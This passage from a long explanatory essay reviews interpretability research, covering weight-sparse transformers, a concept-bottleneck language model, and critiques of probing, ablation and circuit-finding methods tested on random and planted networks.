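otherwise: predict no arrest
```

The list predicted arrests over the next two years about as accurately as COMPAS. It also treats young men differently from young women. Many people would consider that unfair, but anyone who reads the list can see it and object.

Rudin thinks such results are common when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age and number of prior offences. With well-prepared data, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. She thinks this happens because a limited amount of data usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate, and with so many, at least one is likely to be readable.

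Later work mostly supports her on tables. Kruschel and colleagues compared readable models with standard black boxes on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Their readable models were additive, which means that they have the form

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a loan application, one curve might show how income changes the score and another how existing debt does, and a person can examine each one separately. But in 2025 Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which clearly beat earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. The most accurate method for small tables may now be a black box.

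Rudin's claim about tables has little bearing on language models, because text has no columns with meaningful names. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of readable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) conclude that additive models and others of their generation were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. Researchers who want a readable language model have therefore had to constrain neural networks.

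### A network with almost all its connections removed

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from nearly every value in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code with most of these connections removed, leaving as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero.

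The main difference from ordinary training is that after each step, the program keeps only the largest weights in every table of weights and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. It also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each point. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others, which should push the network towards giving each concept its own small set of parts.

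To check this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the circuit behind each one by pruning. Every neuron and other small unit gets a switch. Turning the switch off ablates the unit, fixing it at its average activation. An optimiser then looks for the smallest set of units that still does the task well when everything else is off. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means the circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86% (−ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15).

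One task is to choose the closing quotation mark in Python code. A piece of text can open with a double or a single mark, but the closing mark must match. After `print("hello` the model should choose `")`, and after `print('hello` it should choose `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections, and it works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first layer react to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
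2. A later attention head looks for the place where the detector is active. It copies the recorded type from there to the end of the text. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

In simplified numbers, the first example looks like this:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | +1 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 |

If the head gives 90% of its attention to the second token and 10% to the others, it copies 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the model closes with a double mark. If the mark were single, the detector would still be 1, but the type would be −1 and the head would copy −0.9.

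Gao and colleagues found that the circuit does the task almost perfectly on its own, and that the rest of the network does it badly without the circuit. The circuit's two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, and some of the units do have more than one meaning across the full training data.

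Across the tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar overall loss. Size is only a rough measure of readability, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day per circuit.

The strongest evidence came from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with `]` or, when one list sits inside another, with `]]`. The model detects each open bracket, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The same number of brackets therefore gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only `]`, and long lists caused the same error in dense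 models of similar ability. They also got the model to close a simple list with `]]` by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above it. The explanation thus predicted when the full model would fail on untried inputs, which few of the labels and graphs for dense models have done.

### The cost in computing power

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, both to train and to run, than dense models of similar ability. Much of the gap exists because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's few nonzero numbers are scattered among zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for solid blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the others together do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not close the gap, because it would need extra space for the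 wiring that fetches each number separately.

The restriction also directly reduces ability, since at a fixed overall size a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the language models people use have billions of weights.

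They conclude that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the cost "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train special models because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team would like to build a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and study them as biologists study fruit flies. Others hope to avoid the special training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on extracting circuits by decomposing the weights of existing dense models.

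### Circuits that pruning can invent

The small circuits are evidence about the network only if pruning finds a mechanism that was already there. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than those in dense models, though on one of three tasks the difference was small. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence opening about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model could not have learned this rule from its training text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

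Pruning can do this because an optimiser chooses which parts to remove. In a large network, it can get almost any simple behaviour by removing the parts that would have cancelled it.

Another of Drori's tests shows how that can mislead someone who trusts a neat circuit. The model had to finish sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", meaning Leo. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so matching the first name's gender worked as well as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of those circuits used only the second rule, so they gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model got those sentences right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

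Some units even changed their meaning. One signalled the first person's gender in the pruned network but not in the original.

Drori set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and Drori grants that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori blames the pruning rather than sparse training, which seems right. If so, the claim of circuits 16 times smaller needs checking with a better method of finding them. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because Gao and colleagues tested its predictions on the full, unpruned model. They concede that their circuits in general don't pass the stricter tests of faithfulness that other researchers have proposed.

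### Testing one weight at a time

Pruning always starts from a chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a single weight has a describable job across all the text a model handles. They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on the same stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

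They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. To score a guess, they put the weight back only at the places where the function is true and measured how much of the damage this repaired, which they call recovery. Then they put it back only where the function is false, and called the repaired share the inverse. The score is

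score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For one weight in OpenAI's model, the function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load other people's code. Recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%, so the score was 1. A weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. The function also can't be true at more than half the places in the text, because otherwise a function that is always true would get a perfect score.

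A guess can fit the passages that suggested it but fail on other text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each guess again on ten new samples. They counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high enough.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
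| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

More than half of the apparent successes in the sparse models, and about nine-tenths or more in the dense ones, failed on fresh text. Without this check, the dense models would have looked much more readable than they are.

Even in the better sparse model, about 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass. Some of them may have a meaning that the functions could not express, since nearly all the functions looked only at a word and its neighbours and could not check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the guesses, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A pass shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

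The comparison is also somewhat unfair to dense networks, which spread each computation over many weights, so that a single weight rarely has a clear role. Neurons in dense networks may be more readable than weights, as Cammarata claims, and Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons in dense networks that had no special training. The test is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights readable, but it doesn't measure how much more of the whole network a person could understand.

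### From sparse models to the dense ones in use

Sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so their value depends largely on whether both kinds work in the same way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator, or "bridge", between them at each layer. The training aims to let a computation begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other without changing the dense model's predictions much.

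The bridges let the researchers edit a readable part of the sparse model and carry the edit over to the dense model. They gave both models a piece of text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a part that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output again shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

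This is a promising start, but it consists of two edits to a four-layer network, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The bridges are themselves trained, so a successful edit shows that a piece of information can be translated between the models, not that the dense model computes it in the same steps. The other evidence has the same limit. Sparse and dense models have trouble predicting largely the same tokens, and the long-list trick works on both, but two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

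To reduce the compute that bridges require, Gao and colleagues suggest training a large model's sparse partner only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals. They also admit that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case a sparse partner would be just as hard to read.

### A language model with a list of named concepts

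The company Guide Labs leaves most of the network dense and constrains only the last stage before the output. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes every prediction through a list of concepts (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

The idea comes from the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network that identifies birds, for example, first judges features such as wing colour and beak shape, then names the species from those judgements alone. People can check and correct these judgements. But no list of concepts covers everything, so the network loses information it needs. Later designs added a side channel for whatever the list leaves out, which recovers accuracy but lets the network bypass the concepts.

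Steerling-8B has such a side channel. Its concept module takes h, the network's last set of activations at a given position, and splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of contributions from 33,732 known concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", which were named before training began. The part u comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible word splits into the same three parts. For example, a score of 4 for the word "goal" might consist of 2 from known concepts such as sport, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

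The three parts always add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the other two. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless, so whether the split is informative depends on what training puts in each part.

Guide Labs first built a program that labelled about 11 billion short stretches of text with the concepts in them. The training objective then combined the usual loss for predicting text with penalties for getting those labels wrong, for leaving too much to the remainder and for letting known and discovered concepts carry the same information. Guide Labs also sometimes removed the remainder at random during training so that the model could not depend on it. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in blanked-out words within a block of 64 tokens, whereas most language models always write from left to right. It therefore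 learns to represent a missing word, and Madsen and colleagues use that representation to measure how much each word of the prompt mattered.

### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues compared the model with open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The first column below gives average percentages on seven standard tests before the models learned to follow instructions, and the second gives averages on six tests afterward.

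| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the comparison models before instruction training and about 26% below afterwards. All the comparison models are well behind what the leading companies now offer.

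These gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone, because the models also differ in computing power and training data. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling's weaknesses to mistakes unrelated to readability, such as including too little mathematics and code and blanking out too many words late in training. To isolate the module's effect, they trained many smaller models with and without it. They conclude that it shifts the relationship between computing power and performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. However, the largest of those paired runs used about 1/250 of the computing power of Steerling-8B, and in the smallest models the module made up about 89% of the parameters, which distorts the curves fitted to the runs. The curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. A small, fixed performance penalty is therefore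 plausible, but at full size it remains an extrapolation.

Removing the remainder reduced ability more. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a smaller model, the concepts necessarily accounted for the whole output, but the model's ability fell so much that they put the remainder back.

### What the remainder and the names can hide

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 89% of the output after instruction training, up from 85% after the first training stage, with the remainder accounting for the other 11%. But the 89% includes both known and discovered concepts. In the example of the word "goal", the module's share is 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%, and it would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the discovered ones 3.4. So the concepts named in advance account for at most 89% of the output, and their true share could be far lower. For each prediction,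 the model may use up to 32 known concepts and 128 discovered ones. Researchers can study a discovered concept and name it afterwards, but that has the same problems as labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Guide Labs tested the names of the known concepts by showing people words typical of a concept and asking how well various names fitted. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of closely related concepts 2.72. This shows that the names suit the text they came from. To test the trained model, a language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes most strongly fitted the concept's name. The average was 3.81 out of 5, which is fairly good, but many concepts could still have effects that only loosely match their names.

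Steering gives a more direct test, because a model steered towards the publishing concept should write about publishing. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed. A judge scored the rest of the exercise on two scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, first stage | 0.91 | 1.59 |
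| Steering, first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after special training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The special training used about 400 million tokens, with a concept label on each relevant word, and rewarded the model for responding to the added direction. This improved steering, but the resulting text was still much worse than when the concept was put in the prompt. So the architecture alone did not make the concepts reliable controls, and the model had to learn to respond to them.

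A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sport" concept that also encodes someone's gender. Because a concept's strength can be any number between 0 and 1, the network might learn to use small differences in strength to pass on information unrelated to sport. The reported contribution of "sport" to the output would still be correct, but the name would mislead readers. Koh and colleagues guarded against this by training the final stage on the true concept labels instead of the network's own predictions. Steerling-8B's training mixed the two and then phased out the true labels, since no labels exist when people use the model. After instruction training, the measured overlap between known and discovered concepts also rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so the boundary between the named and unnamed parts was less clear.

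Madsen and colleagues guarantee answers to specific questions, such as which concepts raised the score of a word, but don't claim that people can understand every neuron. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters, and nearly all the rest are in an ordinary dense network that computes the activations the module splits. If the model brings up academic publishing in an answer about football, a user can see that the concept was active and turn it down. To find out why it was active, researchers would have to study the dense layers below with probes, ablations and circuit tracing, as with any other trained network.

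## Do probes and ablations find the real mechanism?

Researchers who apply probes, ablations or circuit tracing to a trained network usually can't check their explanation, because they have no independent account of how the network works. Some have therefore tried these methods on systems they already understand, including a computer chip, networks that have learned nothing, and networks with a planted mechanism.

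### Neuroscience on a computer chip

In his essay *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists studying radios with their usual methods. They would shoot metal particles at many identical radios from close range, then try to match the damaged components to the faults. He thought that people understand a system when they can repair a broken one. According to *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), he also wanted biologists to adopt a formal language, so that their predictions would be clear enough to prove wrong.

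Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment, without noise, which no neuroscientist has for a brain.

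Engineers have a complete explanation of this chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this explanation.

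Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they ran ten seconds of each game starting up. For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew each game's first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors with this effect |
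|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each transistor does a small part of a general operation such as addition, and the games happen to rely on different operations while they start up. A neuroscientist who concluded from the 186 transistors that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors would therefore be wrong, and the labels would probably fail on a fourth game.

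The recordings were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on, as neuroscientists count a neuron's spikes, and compared the counts with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, although none of the five they presented had any direct connection with brightness. Pairs of transistors showed almost no correlation, yet larger groups switched together far more often than independent ones would, as groups of real neurons do. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were little help in explaining how information moved through the chip.

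Some results were true but not very useful. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, and found that some followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They also tested statistically whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall.

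For the wiring analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors around the registers into types according to their connections. Some of the types matched real functions, such as holding a value from one moment to the next. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and nobody could work out from the types how it processes an instruction, even though the complete wiring diagram had been enough to simulate it perfectly.

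Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this meant. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely accepts the criticism of current methods, but Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison misleading. He says that brains have far more redundancy than chips, and that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

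Sejnowski's point about software suggests that disabling a part has a better chance of revealing something about one behaviour in a trained network than in the chip. Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, so no transistor could have contained it. A network has no separate program of this kind, so whatever is specific to French text or quotation marks is in its weights. In other respects the chip was much easier to study, because it had a few thousand identical parts, while a language model has hundreds of thousands of different neurons.

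*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that probing and activation patching repeat the mistake of the chip study by mapping correlations in systems nobody has a theory of. This criticism is fair to probes used alone but less fair to activation patching, which changes the network instead of recording correlations. But the lesions in the chip study also changed the system, and they produced the 186 misleading transistors, so an intervention does not guarantee a correct explanation.

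### Networks that have learned nothing

A method can report a mechanism that isn't there. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scan by a standard procedure of the time, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions. The procedure tested each of the many thousands of small volumes in the scan, so some passed by chance. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, and noise passes the test 5% of the time, about 500 will pass. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests.

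*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same experiment on a language model, Google's BERT (2018), with random weights in place of the trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity related to whether the review was positive. Several parts of the network passed a 5% significance test without correction for multiple comparisons, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance, though this network could not have learned anything about films or opinions.

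Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, as with the salmon. The probe is a harder case because it picks up something real. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and some words are more common in bad reviews. A probe trained on labelled reviews can therefore learn to predict sentiment from these patterns, even though the network only preserves information about the words.

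So it isn't enough for a probe to beat guessing. The paper recommends comparing it with probes trained on null models, systems known to lack the mechanism, such as copies of the network with new random weights. The comparison gives a probability in the usual statistical sense:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough for a test at the 5% level.

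Comparing trained networks with random copies changed the results on three tasks that researchers have used to show what information networks contain. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia. The probe could already explain about 45% of the variation from the numbers that represent each word at the input, before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and the trained layers ended up clearly ahead of the random ones. The trained model therefore adds some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

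Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, a language model described it from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages also activated it. In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. Features from a control, in which each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, scored close to chance.

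The random networks' features could be described accurately because they were simple. Most responded to one token or a handful of tokens, even in later layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is weak evidence that autoencoders have found something the network learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

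Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, three of the four kinds of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be taken as a sign that they were working reasonably well.

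Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, but held some of the directions close to their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model's descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits. The restricted directions could still move a little, so they weren't purely random, but the tests hardly distinguish them from directions that training was free to choose.

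### Circuits planted on purpose

Random networks show how often a method gives a false positive. To test whether it detects a real mechanism, researchers need a network where they already know the mechanism's location. They can make one with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

One such program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". A layer of neurons marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. For the input "x a x", the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. Anyone who studies the finished network should find that one part detects each "x" and another averages the marks.

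Tracr's weights look very different from those of a trained network, which makes the test too easy. Gupta and colleagues therefore built InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to do the same calculations in the same places, which gives them more natural weights.

The newest scores come from Tan, Maynard and colleagues' *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (November 2026). They trained a network on solved examples to recognise which connections belong to a circuit, then tested it on 16 circuits it had not seen. The score is roughly the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's median score was 0.946, and a second method, which starts afresh on each network, reached 0.950. Both were competitive with older methods.

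When a circuit is small, a method can score 0.95 and still rank many wrong connections among the right ones. If 10 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, the average one in the circuit ranks below about 50 connections outside it.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods of searching for circuits in these networks and reports that missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors. A circuit that researchers find this way is therefore more likely to be incomplete than to contain false connections.

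After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. For each of 84 planted circuits, the agents received its location and a few example inputs and outputs. They proposed a role for each part, checked it with ablations or patches, and revised it if it failed. The best score for sorting parts into five categories, such as detector or averager, was 79%, and the best score for describing the circuits' tasks was 83%. Detailed descriptions of the parts scored at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits had only about two parts on average, but stronger models have come out since.

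Methods that succeed on planted circuits may not succeed on circuits that a network learned in training, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Its example is the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". No single combination of search method and measure finds the whole published circuit. It is also uncertain whether the published circuit is correct, because researchers found it by the same kind of experiment. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore uses published circuits only as a starting point, and tests them alongside every new candidate on how well they reproduce the model's answers to unseen prompts.

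### Two parts that do the same job

The following network shows one way that a circuit search can leave something out. It has one input, x, which is 0 or 1, and two neurons that copy it:

h₁ = x

h₂ = x

output = max(h₁, h₂)

When x is 1, the effect of ablating the neurons is as follows.

| Neurons set to zero | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
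| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two neurons, h₁ or h₂, is enough to produce an output, a researcher who ablates one at a time will find that neither matters, although the output depends on having at least one of them. An automated search that permanently discards any part with no effect makes a different mistake. It discards whichever neuron it tests first and then reports that the other is essential.

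Testing every pair would solve the problem here, but the number of tests grows quickly. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

The GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" contains this kind of redundancy. In Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*,

 the main example is a set of three attention heads that write the right name to the output. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" starts at 2.57 on the scale of its output scores. Ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest when added up.

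Some backups do almost nothing until the main heads fail. A small change to the toy network gives the same behaviour:

h₁ = x

h₂ = max(0, x − h₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

h₂ is normally 0, so recording or ablating it gives no reason to think it matters. Ablating h₁ makes h₂ equal to x, so the output doesn't change. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of a part in the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup like this from a useless part.

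Their remedy is to ablate each head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect has grown. On the GPT-2 circuit, this ranked the known backups with a score of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. These scores are on the same kind of scale as those for the planted circuits. The score fell to about 0.40 when the three heads removed were other sets that did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to damage in general. But researchers have to know the main heads before they can look for the backups.

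People call this compensation self-repair, which suggests that the network notices the damage and responds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it needs no such response. Suppose that

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0.4 × h₁

output = h₁ − h₂

When x is 1, h₁ adds 1 to the output and h₂ subtracts 0.4, giving 0.6. Ablating h₁ lowers the output by only 0.6 because h₂, which was already offsetting part of h₁'s contribution, stops doing so. This can look as though something has repaired the other 0.4, even though nothing has.

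Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons in steps, from their normal value to the value they would have for the opposite statement, rather than deleting them. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing at first and then jump. Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 changed in proportion to the size of the step, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between to within about 9% of each part's range.

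The evidence is good for this one task, within the range of values that the neurons normally take, but it doesn't show that every backup works this way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from a Pythia model and found that the backup heads contributed more, while heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped. A single ablation can't separate these two effects, but a series of smaller changes can.

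### Sudden silencing and lasting damage

Redundancy makes a part look less important than it is, but ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. For example, zebra finches' song broke down when a brain region called Nif was suddenly silenced, but recovered after a lasting lesion there. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) traced the difference to HVC, a region that controls song and receives signals from Nif. Silencing Nif disrupted HVC at once, but after a permanent lesion, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. In rats, temporarily silencing the motor cortex likewise ruined a learned skill that returned by itself after permanent damage.

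The sudden method therefore made Nif seem more important to song than it was. Ölveczky, whose laboratory ran the study, warns of precise tools that "the sharper it is, the more careful you have to be" (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that a region was unimportant either. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion studies, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary problems, but those that lose both have lasting problems, as with the two neurons that feed the max function.

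Ablating part of a network is like suddenly silencing part of the bird's brain. Later layers receive values they never received in training, and they can't adjust because the weights are fixed. The closest equivalent to a lasting lesion is to remove the part and continue training. If the behaviour returns, the network can learn to do without that part, but the original network may still have used it.

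Researchers can partly separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the network an unusual value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in an image network with a random disturbance of the same size in the same place. If both do equal damage, the ablation shows only that the network is sensitive there. In that network, how much later parts compensated depended on what the ablated part had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

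### Several explanations for one network

Even with clean experiments, more than one explanation may fit the results, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by searching exhaustively through the possible explanations of toy networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, whether they first located a circuit and then interpreted it, or first proposed an algorithm and then looked for neurons that matched it. They found them even in random networks, and many remained after they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour with the fewest parts.

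Researchers often test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. In the max network, h₁ alone passes this test perfectly, and so do h₂ alone and the two together. The true circuit is the pair, but preferring the smallest circuit eliminates it and leaves h₁ and h₂ tied. No rule that treats the neurons equally can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

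More interventions can settle which candidate mechanism is the real one. Suppose x is 0, and a researcher sets one neuron to 1, the value it would have had if x were 1. Each candidate then gives a definite prediction.

| Explanation | Output when x is 1 | x is 0, h₁ set to 1 | x is 0, h₂ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only h₁ matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only h₂ matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
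| The network itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

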